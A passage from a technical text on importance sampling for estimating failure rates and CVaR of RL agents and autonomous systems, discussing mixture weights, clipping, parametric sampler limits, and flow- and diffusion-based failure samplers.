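| 400 nominal | 5% ± 1.1 | 9% ± 1.4 |
| 400 from the sampler | 5% ± 0.3 | 5% ± 0.3 |
| 80 nominal, 320 from the sampler, separate weights | 5% ± 0.6 | 5.8% ± 0.7 |
| 80 nominal, 320 from the sampler, mixture weights | 5% ± 0.4 | 9% ± 2.2 |

Separate weights count the trapdoor at a fifth of its true rate, because four-fifths of the batch had no chance of drawing it. Mixture weights give the right failure rate on average whether or not there is a trapdoor, and they lose very little precision if there isn't one. If there is one, the test is less precise than ordinary testing, since only 80 episodes could have found it. Precision can't fall much further than this, because mixture weights give at least about the precision of the reference episodes alone. The larger standard error is also a sign that the sampler is undersampling something, and the next refit can shift it towards the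 trapdoor if its distribution family allows.

Kim found a similar contrast with three Gaussian samplers for a nominal distribution with several peaks. Estimates with mixture weights varied less than those from ordinary sampling, while estimates with separate weights varied more, because a draw from the far edge of one Gaussian got a huge weight even when another Gaussian covered the same region well.

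A tester can use the same formula to pool batches from successive rounds. The denominator is then the average of all the rounds' sampler densities, weighted by the number of draws from each. This requires computing every sampler's density at every context, which takes almost no time compared with running the agent.

### What clipping does to an estimate

Clipping, which made the maze sampler drift, also distorts the estimated failure rate. Limiting weights to between 1/5 and 5 raises the weight of almost every maze failure to 0.2. The estimate becomes about 0.56 × 0.2, or 11%, more than twice the true rate. Running more episodes makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

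The upper limit has the opposite effect. In the example with a guard probability of 0.999, it reduces the weight of an unguarded maze from 800 to 5. The impossible estimates of 205% disappear, but the trapdoor now contributes 0.025 percentage points on average instead of 4. In general, a failure whose true weight $w$ is above 5 counts for only $5/w$ of its proper share. An upper limit can therefore only lower the estimated failure rate, which is the dangerous kind of error in a safety test, while a lower limit can only raise it.

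The final estimate should therefore use unclipped weights, even if the refits used clipped ones. Mixture weights don't need clipping from above, because sampling from the mixture keeps them within the same limit of 5 by drawing more of the neglected contexts, which introduces no bias.

### The square-root rule

In the maze, the payment determines whether the agent fails. The delivery robot, however, succeeds half of the time even on ice. When the setting doesn't fully determine the outcome, the failure distribution is no longer the best sampler.

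To find it, write $f(c)$ for the failure probability in context $c$. The part of the variance that depends on the sampler is

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[w^2 y\big] = \sum_c q(c)\,\frac{p(c)^2}{q(c)^2}\,f(c) = \sum_c \frac{p(c)^2 f(c)}{q(c)}$$

The tester wants the smallest sum for probabilities $q(c)$ that add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one context to another must make no difference, so $p(c)^2 f(c)/q(c)^2$ has the same value everywhere. Solving for $q(c)$ gives

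$$q(c) \propto p(c)\sqrt{f(c)}$$

For the robot, the products are 0.9 × 0.1 on dry pavement, 0.09 × 0.316 on wet pavement and 0.01 × 0.707 on ice, which give shares of 72%, 23% and 6%. The table compares this sampler with three others for a test of 1,000 trips. The true failure rate is 2.3%.

| Sampler | Dry / wet / icy | Failures seen | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 90 / 9 / 1 | 23 | 0.47 |
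| Failure distribution | 39 / 39 / 22 | 152 | 0.47 |
| Tilted, η = 10 | 37 / 9 / 54 | 285 | 0.55 |
| Square-root rule | 72 / 23 / 6 | 58 | 0.39 |

The failure distribution yields more than six times as many failures as ordinary testing, but the estimate of their rate is no better. If $q(c) = p(c)f(c)/\mu$, the sum above reduces to $\mu$ times the nominal probability of all contexts where the agent can fail. If it can fail in every context, this is the same value as for nominal draws. Dry pavement shows why the extra failures don't help. The agent fails on 1 in 100 dry trips, so 391 dry trips produce about four failures, each with a weight of 2.3. Ordinary testing makes 900 dry trips and produces about nine failures, each with a weight of 1, so its estimate for dry pavement varies less. The tilted sampler produces the most failures and has the largest error.

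Even the best sampler reduces the robot's variance by only a third, compared with an 11-fold cut in the maze, because much of the outcome on a given surface is due to chance. A tester who wants both a list of failures and a failure rate has to compromise or split the budget. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues) addresses this for automated vehicles with a method that favours regions of poor performance while estimating the rate of adverse events.

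The rule requires $f(c)$, which the tester doesn't know, but researchers have applied it with a learned failure predictor, as a later section describes. The square root reduces the effect of errors in the estimate, so overestimating $f$ by a factor of 100 raises the context's weight in the sampler only tenfold. But if a context's estimated failure probability is zero, the sampler will never visit it, so the tester still needs a nominal share.

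### Estimating the CVaR

The failure rate ignores how bad the failures are. To estimate the CVaR from a skewed batch, the tester first sorts the episodes from the lowest return upwards and adds up their weights until the sum reaches $\alpha n$. The return at that point, $\hat r$, estimates the return that cuts off the worst fraction α. The CVaR estimate is then

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha = \hat r - \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\max(\hat r - R_i,\,0)$$

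which is the form for returns of the estimator that Kim states for costs. Starting from the worst episodes matters with a sampler that leaves out safe contexts. In the maze the weights add up to only about $0.2n$, so a tester who started from the best episodes would never reach the 95% mark.

Kim also gives formulas for the errors in large samples. For 400 episodes in the maze without a trapdoor, the formulas yield the following values.

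| Quantity | True value | Standard error, nominal | Standard error, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.05 | 0.011 | 0.0033 |
| Payment that cuts off the worst 5% | 44.4 | 7.0 | 2.1 |
| Mean payment in the worst 5% | 76.4 | 10.0 | 1.7 |

The variance of the estimated mean payment falls about 34-fold, three times the reduction for the failure rate estimate. A few very large payments strongly affect this mean. Such payments are rare in the nominal batch, but the sampler draws them often and gives them small weights.

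The ideal sampler for the CVaR draws each context in proportion to its nominal probability multiplied by how far its cost exceeds the threshold, so it favours more extreme contexts than the ideal sampler for the failure rate. Kim points out that if the threshold is estimated and the estimate is too high, the sampler draws only episodes with costs above it, which push the next estimate higher still. He recommends replacing the sharp cut-off with a gradual one, widening it while the estimate is uncertain, and starting with a less extreme tail than the one of interest.

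His results are mixed. On an artificial cost distribution whose true 99th percentile was 20.5, 30 ordinary draws gave an estimate of 13.1 ± 7.5, while the adaptive samplers gave averages between 19.7 and 20.5, with spreads of 0.6 to 1.6. He then tested a trained agent that crossed a 20 × 20 grid and misperceived its position at one step in ten. Over 100,000 ordinary episodes, the mean cost of the worst 5% was 16.5. With 1,000 episodes, the weighted estimate of this mean was 15.7 ± 0.4 and the ordinary one 16.5 ± 1.0, so the weighted estimate varied less but was too low by about twice its spread. From 10,000 episodes on, weighting had no clear advantage. These comparisons are rough, with only three runs per setting, but one would expect a steady, low estimate if the sample is missing the most heavily weighted episodes.

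### NASA's resampling from a failure policy

Adaptive stress testing finds likely failures but not how often they happen. Lipkis and Agogino, who work at NASA, built a sampler from its results in order to estimate that rate. They first train the adversary from many starting states, until it has a failure policy that maps each state to the disturbance most likely to lead to failure. They then run new simulations. At each step, the program draws a disturbance from the nominal distribution and, with probability $1-\varepsilon$, shifts it by the failure policy's choice. If disturbances average zero, their distribution is

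$$q(x_t) = \varepsilon\,p(x_t) + (1-\varepsilon)\,p\big(x_t - \pi^*(s_t)\big)$$

where $\pi^*(s_t)$ is the choice of the failure policy in state $s_t$. The shift keeps the natural variation around each learned failure. It doesn't work for disturbances with hard limits, because a shifted distribution can leave part of the permitted range uncovered.

The program multiplies the weights of all steps to get the weight of the run. Each step's weight is at most $1/\varepsilon$, so the weight of a run with $n$ steps can be as high as $(1/\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and 20 steps, this limit is $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion. A tester who samples only contexts makes one draw per run, so the limit stays at 5.

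If the adversary has produced several failure sequences, the program has to pick one at the start of each run and follow it throughout. One sequence might push an aircraft left at every step and another push it right. If the program chose between them again at each step, the pushes would mostly cancel out.

Lipkis and Agogino's test case is an aircraft landing in gusty wind, which is simple enough that the true failure probability can be calculated as 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. From 10 million sampled landings, they estimated 3.3 × 10⁻¹³ with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. Ordinary testing would need about 15 trillion landings for comparable precision. But the standard error is 42% of the estimate, which corresponds to an effective sample size of only about six failures, so a few heavily weighted failures may well have dominated the estimate.

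They also trained a failure policy, which controlled the pilots' commands, against ACAS sXu, the version of ACAS X for small drones. In 97% of runs, two aircraft came within 50 feet of each other horizontally and 15 feet vertically. Like the 56% in the maze, this is a raw rate measured under an adversary, so it doesn't estimate the risk in ordinary flight.

Lipkis and Agogino note that such estimates tend to be too low because the sampler can concentrate too much within one kind of failure. They suggest adding ordinary simulations to get an upper bound on the overall failure rate. In the maze, the reference episodes can provide this bound.

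In 2025, Lipkis and Agogino stopped using importance weights because the variance of the weights can be unacceptably high or even infinite. Instead, they start from a failure the adversary found and change its disturbances a little at a time. The program accepts a change only if the run still fails, and it sometimes rejects changes that make the run less probable. This procedure, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, eventually produces runs from the failure distribution.

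Such runs alone cannot give the failure rate, because all of them fail. The program therefore also samples from a series of distributions between the nominal one and the failure distribution, each penalising the miss distance more heavily than the last. It then calculates the logarithm of the failure probability from the average miss distance along this series, without using weights. On two simple problems, the estimates were slightly too high, but the error shrank as the number of samples grew. The method assumes that the tester controls all the randomness, so it does not directly apply to an agent that can pass one run and fail another in the same context.

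## Where parametric samplers fail

The Guarded Maze suits its sampler because larger payments always make the outcome worse for an agent on the short path, and raising the mean of an exponential distribution makes larger payments more likely. A parametric sampler, which comes from a fixed family such as Gaussian or Beta, does badly when no distribution in the family fits the set of contexts where the agent fails. Greenberg and colleagues list this among the limits of their method in the RoML paper, because the user has to choose the family in advance and every family carries assumptions about the context space.

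### Two failure regions

Suppose the context is a single number with a uniform nominal distribution from 0 to 1, and the agent fails whenever it lies between 0.20 and 0.25 or between 0.75 and 0.80. A tester fits a Gaussian to the failures by the cross-entropy rule, which for a Gaussian means matching their mean and standard deviation. The mean is 0.5, halfway between the two regions, and the standard deviation is about 0.275. The sampler draws most often around 0.5, where the agent never fails. Only about 9% of its draws hit a failure, compared with 10% for uniform sampling, and another 7% fall outside the permitted range.

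The fitting rule heavily penalises a sampler that leaves out part of the target. When the target has two separate regions, a sampler with a single peak therefore spreads over both, which it can do only by also covering the gap between them.

RoML's sampler would fail in a different way. In most of the experiments, each setting has a Beta distribution with one adjustable number $\phi$, whose density is proportional to

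$$\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\right)^{2\phi-1}$$

The sampler's density can only rise steadily from 0 to 1, fall steadily, or stay flat, so it can favour one end of the range but never the middle. For the two failure regions, the best fit is the uniform distribution, $\phi$ = 0.5, so the sampler never moves away from it. The same would happen with a single failure region around 0.5.

A parameter that stays at its nominal value is therefore weak evidence that a setting doesn't matter. In the sine-curve experiment, Greenberg and colleagues concluded that phase had no effect because its parameter didn't move. They may well be right, but with this family of distributions, the parameter also wouldn't have moved if the difficult phases had been in the middle of the range.

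### Why small batches settle on one region

The Gaussian is centred at 0.5 when batches are large enough for both regions to appear equally often. In a batch of 40 uniform draws, four fail on average, and there is a 23% chance that all the failures come from one region. If that happens, the refitted Gaussian is about as narrow as that region, and its samples will almost never fall in the other.

An uneven batch can have the same result one round later. With three failures in the lower region and one in the upper, the new Gaussian has a mean of 0.36 and puts 7% of its draws in the lower region and 2% in the upper. The importance weights correct this on average, since each upper failure now counts almost four times as much as a lower one. But the next 40 draws have a 47% chance of containing no upper failure to weight. The optimisation version of the method has no weights, so it lacks this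 correction.

A sampler that has collapsed onto one region gives a weighted failure-rate estimate of 5% instead of 10%, but it looks successful because the agent fails about 92% of its tests. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports a similar bias in two existing adaptive samplers. The bias tended to grow with fewer draws and rarer failures.

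Reference samples help only partly. If 8 of the 40 samples in each batch come from the nominal distribution, each batch has a 34% chance of hitting the lost region. When a batch does, the refit stretches the Gaussian across the gap again, so the sampler alternates between covering one region and wasting most of its draws between the two. More episodes don't solve this either. *Breaking the Tuning Barrier* (2026), a paper on testing electronic circuits, notes that the error with Gaussian samplers stays high even with more samples.

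The obvious remedy is a mixture of several Gaussians, each with its own mean, spread and share of the draws. In an experiment with a two-peaked target, *Adaptive Importance Sampling in General Mixture Classes* (2007) found that the best mixture of two Gaussians did about three times better than the best single Gaussian on each performance measure. But the tester has to choose how many components to use. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that the usual fitting procedure cannot remove unneeded components, which may make the calculation numerically unstable, and adds a penalty that gradually eliminates them. The next section covers mixtures in more detail, as well as neural samplers such as flows and diffusion models.

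### Moss's variants for few evaluations

Searches for a single worst context have a related problem with local minima, which are contexts where the agent does worse than in all similar ones but better than in the worst context overall. According to Moss (2020), in *Cross-Entropy Method Variants for Optimization*, a search can avoid them with enough evaluations and an initial distribution wide enough to cover the space. When each run of the agent is slow, a tester may not have time for enough evaluations.

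To get more out of each run, Moss's main variant fits a Gaussian process to every result in the batch, not just the worst ones. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts the outcome in untested contexts and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. The program then draws ten times as many contexts as it had real runs and scores them with the model. It also starts a short cross-entropy search around each of the worst real results, using only the model. Finally, it refits the sampler to the worst real and predicted results. A second variant fits a mixture of Gaussians instead of a single Gaussian, with one component for each of the worst real results.

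The test function has two inputs, 48 local minima and one global minimum. Moss (2021), in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, reports the distance from the best point found to the global minimum, averaged over 50 repetitions.

| Test | Standard method | Gaussian process | Gaussian process and mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 evaluations, starting at the minimum | 23 | 12 | 17 |
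| 100 evaluations, starting 71 units away | 139 | 18 | 33 |
| 50 evaluations, starting at the minimum | 43 | 17 | 22 |

All the local minima lie within about 12 units of the global minimum. The standard searches ended an average of 23 units from it, so some must have stopped in the flat region beyond the local minima rather than in one of them. When it started far away, the standard method ended farther from the global minimum, on average, than it began.

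The mixture did worse than the single Gaussian in all three tests, although Moss had expected it to do better on a function with many minima. Running more of the evaluations in the early rounds also failed. The average distance was 8.5 with equal batches and 25 or more with the front-loaded schedules.

The extra computation took between half a second and 28 seconds per search, which matters little if each run of the agent is slow. But the test function has no randomness and the methods look for one lowest point, so the results support using a model to reduce the number of evaluations, but not to cover several failure regions.

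### Settings that matter in combination

When RoML varies several physical properties of a simulated body, it draws each one independently from its own Beta distribution. This can miss some failures that depend on a combination of settings.

Suppose a car is tested at ten levels of road friction and ten speeds, with all 100 combinations equally likely, and it fails only when friction is lowest and speed is highest. All failures then share the same friction and speed, so refitting the sampler to the failures puts every test on that combination.

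Now suppose the car slows down whenever its speed is clearly too high for the road. It fails only when the speed is slightly too high, because it then misjudges the grip. Each friction level has one such speed, which increases with friction, so ten combinations fail. The table gives the share of tests that fail once the sampler has the best fit.

| Sampler | Fails at one combination | Fails at ten borderline combinations |
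|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 1% | 10% |
| Friction and speed drawn separately | 100% | 10% |
| Friction and speed drawn together | 100% | 100% |

In the second case, every friction level and every speed appears equally often among the failures. Neither setting looks unusual by itself, so the refit changes nothing, no matter how large the batch is.

A Gaussian that includes correlations can represent a correlation between high speed and high friction, but it needs many more parameters. For ten settings, independent Gaussians have 20 parameters and a correlated one has 65. For the 63 settings in the CARLA benchmark of Kang and colleagues, the counts are 126 and 2,079. A correlated Gaussian also can't fit a curved band of failures, only a straight one. If an engineer already suspects the relationship, replacing speed with the difference between the speed and the highest safe speed for that friction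 reduces the number of parameters needed to one.

The sampler in the CeSoR paper's driving benchmark has the same limitation with the order of events. Its five probabilities can make the lead car accelerate and emergency-brake more often, but they can't specify that one action follows the other.

### The edge of the tail and lost support

Even with one failure region and one environment setting, a parametric family may have the wrong shape. The maze sampler is an example, with only 56% of its draws in the tail. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that an exponential family has this limit.

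A tester could instead use an exponential distribution that starts at the threshold of 44.4. This would match the tail exactly only if the estimated threshold were correct. If the estimate were 50, the sampler would never draw the 16% of failures that lie below 50. Greenberg and colleagues avoid this risk by allowing only families of distributions whose support, the set of contexts that can be drawn, is the same for all parameter values. They concede that such a sampler generally cannot reproduce the tail exactly and therefore gains less efficiency than their theory predicts for a perfect one.

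Support can also shrink gradually. Suppose a tester samples uniformly between two adjustable limits and resets the limits to the lowest and highest failing contexts in each batch. With ten failures per batch, the new range covers on average 9/11 of the old one. After five rounds, only 37% of the failure region is left, and the sampler cannot recover the rest without reference samples. In the 2007 work on mixtures, runs that lose necessary support are called "disastrous" because their estimates may stay wrong however many samples they use.

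A Gaussian sampler always gives every context some probability, but it can become too narrow. Suppose the context is nominally Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent fails above 3. The failing contexts have a mean of 3.28 and a standard deviation of 0.27, and a Gaussian refit to them has the same mean and standard deviation. About 86% of draws from the new sampler fail, compared with 0.13% of nominal draws. However, the new sampler draws contexts above 4.6 less often than nominal testing does, and contexts above 5 less than 1/5,000 as often.

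This makes the variance of the estimated failure rate infinite. The variance depends on the integral of $p(c)^2/q(c)$ over the failures. For a sampler with variance $s^2$, $p(c)^2$ shrinks like $e^{-c^2}$ while $1/q(c)$ grows roughly like $e^{c^2/(2s^2)}$, so the integral is finite only if $s^2$ is large enough. *Optimal Importance Sampling Densities for Estimating Several Expectations at Once* (2026) states that the sampler's variance must be at least half the nominal variance in every direction where the failures extend without limit. The sampler here has a variance of only 0.07, which is too small to meet this condition.

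The estimated rate would hardly change, because only 0.2% of the failures lie above 4.6. The gap matters more if the most extreme contexts cause the largest losses. A tester can avoid the gap by fitting only the mean and keeping the nominal variance, but the share of failing draws then drops from 86% to 61%.

### A badly chosen family in the server benchmark

The server benchmark in the CeSoR paper is a useful test of how much harm a poor parametric family does. Each episode simulates one hour, and about one episode in 72 has a peak in demand. When a peak starts, the rate of incoming requests doubles and then gradually returns to normal. The sampler can change only the per-second probability of a peak.

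Nearly all bad episodes have exactly one peak, since two or more occur in only about one nominal episode in 10,000. The sampler cannot reproduce this pattern. If it raises the average to one peak per episode, 37% of episodes have no peak, 37% have one and 26% have two or more. If it raises the average to three, only 5% have no peak, but 80% have two or more.

CeSoR's agent still did well. Besides the lower cost in the worst 1% of episodes, its mean cost was 33% below GCVaR's and only 7% above that of the agent trained for average return. When Greenberg and colleagues repeated the experiment without the sampler, both the mean and the CVaR were worse. They take this as evidence that the method works even with a poor parametric family.

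That is reasonable for training, where an agent can learn to handle peaks from episodes that have too many of them. But a tester with a fixed agent would spend a quarter of the episodes on a situation that hardly ever occurs. Without any additional parameters, the sampler could first draw whether an episode has a peak and, if so, draw its time at random. A single probability would then control how often peaks occur, which is what the tester wants to change.

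### Contexts without an order

Gaussian and Beta samplers assume that nearby contexts are similar. Greenberg and colleagues point out that some sets of tasks have no natural order, such as classification problems that each use a different selection of categories.

A tester's contexts might be 1,000 warehouse layouts. Numbering them would be no more informative than using random seeds. The sampler could give each layout its own probability, but a batch of 400 uniform draws would include only about 330 of them. Refitting to the failures would then set the probability of the other 670 to zero, even though they were never tested. Greenberg and colleagues suggest looking for a numerical description that places similar tasks close together. For the warehouses, this might be aisle width and the number of blind corners. This works only if the description includes whatever makes the agent fail.

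### Chance and a wrong nominal distribution

The CeSoR paper also acknowledges that a sampler has limited influence if the context controls only part of the randomness, as with the delivery robot. Chance failures also shift the sampler back towards the nominal distribution. Suppose an agent fails by chance in 5% of episodes in any context, and always fails in a region with nominal probability 0.5%. A batch of 400 nominal episodes contains about 20 chance failures and two from the region, so a sampler that matches the failure distribution would put only 9% of its draws in the region. A tester who mainly wants contexts that cause failures can rerun each failing context twice and keep those that fail both times. This takes about 44 extra episodes and removes nearly all the chance failures.

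RoML lists as a limitation that it assumes a known nominal distribution, which is true of every weighted estimate. If the mean payment in the maze were 40 instead of 32, the rate of payments above 44.4 would be 6.6%, not 5%. The rate of payments above 200 would be 3.5 times the calculated rate, so the error grows towards the extremes, where a stress test spends most of its episodes. The standard error doesn't account for this mistake. A tester can recompute the weights for several plausible nominal distributions without rerunning the agent, as long as the sampler has covered the contexts each one makes common.

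### What a small number of parameters buys

These limits come from using few parameters, which also has large advantages. In the maze, for example, 80 equally weighted failures are enough to estimate the mean payment to within about 11%. *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models* (2018) describes a range of samplers, from those with far fewer parameters than simulation runs to those with about as many. The more flexible samplers can match any pattern of failures, but they are harder to fit or to draw from.

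Greenberg and colleagues note that a simple sampler can also generalise from a finite batch, learning which part of a continuous space is difficult, including contexts it has never drawn. The poor results of the naive adversary, which stores five tasks, suggest that a list of past failures can't do this.

People can also interpret the parameters. In the driving benchmark, they show roughly how much turning and emergency braking by the lead car corresponds to the worst 1% of episodes. In a mixture, the component means often mark regions where the system is likely to fail.

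A parametric sampler is therefore a good first choice when the task gets steadily harder as each setting moves in one direction, as is often true of payments, rainfall and body mass. It is a worse choice for agents built on language models, whose performance can rise and fall repeatedly as a setting changes. The tester can check the assumption of steady change with little extra work by comparing the sampler's failure rate with that of the reference samples and plotting the failing contexts as well as the fitted parameters. In the two-region example, the failure rates would be 9% for the sampler and 10% for the reference samples, and the plot would show two separate clusters.

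## Samplers that can represent several failure regions

If a plot of failing contexts shows two separate clusters, a tester can give each cluster its own Gaussian. In the two-region example, a mixture of two well-placed Gaussians puts 92% of its draws on failures, compared with 9% for a single Gaussian. Placing the Gaussians is hard when nobody knows how many failure regions exist or where they are. Neural samplers can also fit irregularly shaped regions, but training them usually takes thousands of agent runs, and some don't provide the densities that importance weights require.

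### Mixtures

To draw from a mixture, a program first picks component $k$ with probability $a_k$ and then draws a context from that component. The density is a weighted sum,

$$q(c) = \sum_k a_k\,q_k(c)$$

so the importance weight $p(c)/q(c)$ is as easy to compute as for a single Gaussian.

Fitting is harder because the data don't show which component should cover which failure. The usual procedure divides each failure among the components according to their "responsibilities":

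$$r_k(c) = \frac{a_k\,q_k(c)}{q(c)}$$

The program then refits each component's mean and spread to all the selected contexts, weighting each context by its importance weight times the component's responsibility for it. It repeats both steps until the components stop changing.

Suppose two Gaussian components with standard deviation 0.1 start at 0.4 and 0.6. The first has 99.6% of the responsibility for a failure at 0.225, so the two move to different regions immediately. If both start at 0.5, they share every failure equally, so they are refit identically and never separate. If the first batch contains failures from only one region, both components move there. Each component also needs enough failures of its own, so the number of agent runs grows roughly with the number of components.

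### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow replaces the Gaussian shape with a learned map. The program draws a point $z$ from a simple base distribution, usually a Gaussian, and a neural network turns it into a context $c = f(z)$. The map is smooth and reversible, so each context comes from exactly one $z$. This makes the density computable:

$$q(c) = q_0\big(f^{-1}(c)\big)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f^{-1}(c)}{\partial c}\right|$$

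The first factor is the base density at the point that the map sends to $c$. The second accounts for how much the map squeezes or stretches space around that point, since squeezing raises the density.

A map for the two-region example is easy to build by hand. With $z$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the map sends the lowest 49% of that range to the lower failure region and the highest 49% to the upper one, and stretches the middle 2% across the gap between them. The density is then 0.49/0.05 = 9.8 in each failure region and 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 in the gap. The agent fails in 98% of the draws, and each failure has a weight of 1/9.8, or about 0.1. A continuous map has to put some probability in the gap, but the amount can be very small.

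Real flows stack several simple layers. In one common type, half of the settings pass through a layer unchanged, and a network uses them to scale and shift the other half:

$$x_1 = z_1, \qquad x_2 = z_2\,e^{s(z_1)} + t(z_1)$$

The program reverses the layer by subtracting the shift and dividing by the scale. The density changes by a factor of $e^{-s}$ for each scaled setting. The next layer swaps the two halves. If $x_1$ is friction and $x_2$ is speed, the network can learn to shift the speed to the borderline value for each friction. A flow can therefore represent the ten borderline combinations that independent samplers could not.

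A tester can fit a flow by maximizing the same weighted likelihood as in the cross-entropy method, using gradient steps instead of a formula for the mean.

### A cyclist at an intersection

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2020) were early users of flows for this purpose, in *Multimodal Safety-Critical Scenarios Generation for Decision-Making Algorithms Evaluation*. In the CARLA driving simulator, a car followed a set route through an intersection while a cyclist crossed at constant speed. The context consisted of four numbers giving the cyclist's starting position and velocity. The flow received the car's route as an extra input, so one network worked for every route.

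Ding and colleagues trained the flow by weighting each context by the sum of its risk, based on how close the car came to the cyclist, and its estimated likelihood in recordings of real intersections. This target differs from the failure distribution, which multiplies probability by failure rate, because a common but harmless starting position still gets some weight. A tester with a nominal distribution could correct for the difference afterwards, since the flow's density is known.

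A separate search chose the training contexts. It moved points towards higher values of

$$r(c) - \gamma\,q(c)$$

where $r$ is the risk and $q$ the flow's current density. Once the flow had learned a dangerous region, that region's score fell and the search moved elsewhere. Training took about 3,000 simulations, compared with 100,000 when uniform draws replaced the search. Both figures are rough, because a person judged when the samples had stopped changing.

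After training, every scenario from the flow caused a collision, compared with 9% of uniformly drawn ones. A single Gaussian reached 97% and a Gaussian mixture 98%, each with about 1,000 simulations, though one component of the mixture had nearly all the weight. A version of the flow with a different search reached 100% while covering only one region. The collision rate therefore doesn't measure how many regions a sampler covers, and Ding and colleagues had only pictures of the samples as evidence of coverage.

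They also used the flow to compare six reinforcement-learning agents. The agents' collision rates were almost indistinguishable with uniformly drawn cyclists but differed clearly with cyclists drawn from the flow. In the second test, the agent that had learned to predict the cyclist's movement did best.

### Flows that push each other apart

Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, combine the two ideas. Their method draws from several Gaussians and passes all the draws through one shared flow. The flow learns the general shape of the failure regions, while the Gaussians specialise in different ones. Training minimises

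$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}} - \lambda\sum_k \mathrm{JSD}(q_k\,\|\,q)$$

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. It is zero for a component that matches the whole mixture, so subtracting it rewards components for being different. A reversible map leaves this divergence unchanged, which means that the repulsion moves only the Gaussians and the flow learns from the fit alone.

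Training can start without any failures because it uses a graded score, such as the miss distance, and a failure threshold that starts out lenient and gradually tightens. Early on, 30–50% of the draws come from a very broad distribution, and this share falls to 5–15% by the end.

The clearest test of the mixture has two inputs and four separate, equally probable failure regions. Together, the regions contain about one in 92,000 nominal draws. The table gives the typical relative error of the estimated failure rate over 100 repetitions.

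| Draws per training round | Total evaluations | Error, two components | Error, four components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37,000 | 51% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 72,000 | 49% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 352,000 | 42% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 702,000 | 38% | 1.4% |

A sampler that missed two of the four regions would give an estimate 50% too low, which is about the error with two components. Using nineteen times as many evaluations barely reduced this error, while adding two more components removed nearly all of it. But adding components can also increase the error. On another shape, with 50 draws per round, it rose from 8% with two components to 18% with four.

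Helal and Elvira recommend using as many components as there are failure regions, if that number is known. A tester usually doesn't know it, but can add components until the estimated failure rate stops rising.

They tested only mathematical functions from reliability engineering, in which the inputs fully determine whether the system fails, and did not test any agents. For the final estimate, they dropped the broad distribution and drew only from the learned mixture, so the weights had no upper limit. A tester could instead draw a share of the samples from the nominal distribution and compute mixture weights, since the density of every component is available.

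### GoFlow

Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, did test a flow on trained agents, but they wanted it to find contexts where the agent succeeds. Domain randomization means varying a simulator's settings during training so that the agent copes with differences between simulation and reality. If the settings vary too widely, the agent spends its time on impossible contexts and learns little. Their method, GoFlow, therefore looks for a broad distribution of contexts in which the agent does well:

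$$\max_q\;\; \mathbb{E}_q[V(c)] + \lambda\,H(q) - \kappa\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_{\text{old}}\,\|\,q)$$

The first term is the agent's mean return, the second is an entropy bonus, and the third keeps the sampler from changing too quickly between updates.

Curtis and colleagues compared GoFlow with uniform sampling, training in one fixed context, and three simpler learned samplers: a Gaussian, independent Beta distributions, and expanding intervals. They measured the share of 4,096 uniformly drawn contexts in which the trained agent passed a set return. The table also shows the mean return in the worst tenth.

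| Task | Contexts passed: GoFlow | Contexts passed: best alternative | Worst tenth: GoFlow | Worst tenth: uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 13.8% | 10.3% (Gaussian) | −821 | −920 |
| Ant | 5.6% | 1.4% (uniform) | 198 | 362 |
| Quadcopter | 1.0% | 0.7% (Gaussian) | −1.0 | −2.3 |
| Quadruped | 27.5% | 8.6% (fixed context) | −2.8 | 0.1 |
| Humanoid | 27.4% | 19.5% (uniform) | 377 | 657 |
| Gear insertion | 3.5% | 1.2% (Beta) | 14.2 | 8.6 |

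GoFlow passed the most contexts in every task, but judging by the reported standard errors, its lead over the best alternative is clear only for the cartpole and the quadruped. On a real robot arm, its agent inserted a gear in 9 of 10 attempts, while the others succeeded in 3 to 6. Ten attempts are too few to be confident that an agent with 9 successes is better than one with 6.

In three of the six tasks, the agent trained with GoFlow did worse in the worst tenth than the one trained on uniform draws. This is expected because the objective steers training away from contexts where the agent does badly. A stress test has to favor those contexts, so the tester must replace $V(c)$ with $-V(c)$ or with the failure probability.

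Reversing that term isn't enough. Curtis and colleagues chose very wide ranges, such as a quadcopter mass between 0.01 and 20. Even their best quadcopter agent failed in 99% of those contexts, so a reversed sampler would have almost nothing to learn, because nearly every context is already a failure. They also estimated the return and entropy terms from uniform draws, to stop the flow from collapsing onto a small region. If only one context in 10,000 fails, 1,000 uniform draws have about a 10% chance of including a failure. The tester would need weighted draws from the flow itself, along with reference samples. The flow was also sometimes unstable in training, and a larger $\kappa$ reduced the instability but required more simulation.

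### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into samples. During training, a program adds a little Gaussian noise to each example at every step,

$$x_k = \sqrt{1-\nu_k}\;x_{k-1} + \sqrt{\nu_k}\;\varepsilon_k$$

until only noise is left. A neural network learns to undo these steps. To draw a new sample, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly.

The failure sampler of Delecki and colleagues, DiFS, uses a diffusion model to generate whole sequences of disturbances. The network also receives a desired "robustness", a number that measures how far a run stays from failure. For the lunar lander, this is the distance between the touchdown point and the edge of the pad. The procedure resembles the cross-entropy method:

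1. Draw 10,000 sequences from the nominal distribution, run the system on each, and train the network on the sequences and their robustness. Set the threshold to the median robustness.
2. Use the network to generate 10,000 new sequences, with requested robustness levels spread evenly between the threshold and failure.
3. Run the system on these sequences and record their actual robustness.
4. Retrain the network on all stored sequences at or below the threshold, and lower the threshold to the median of the new batch.
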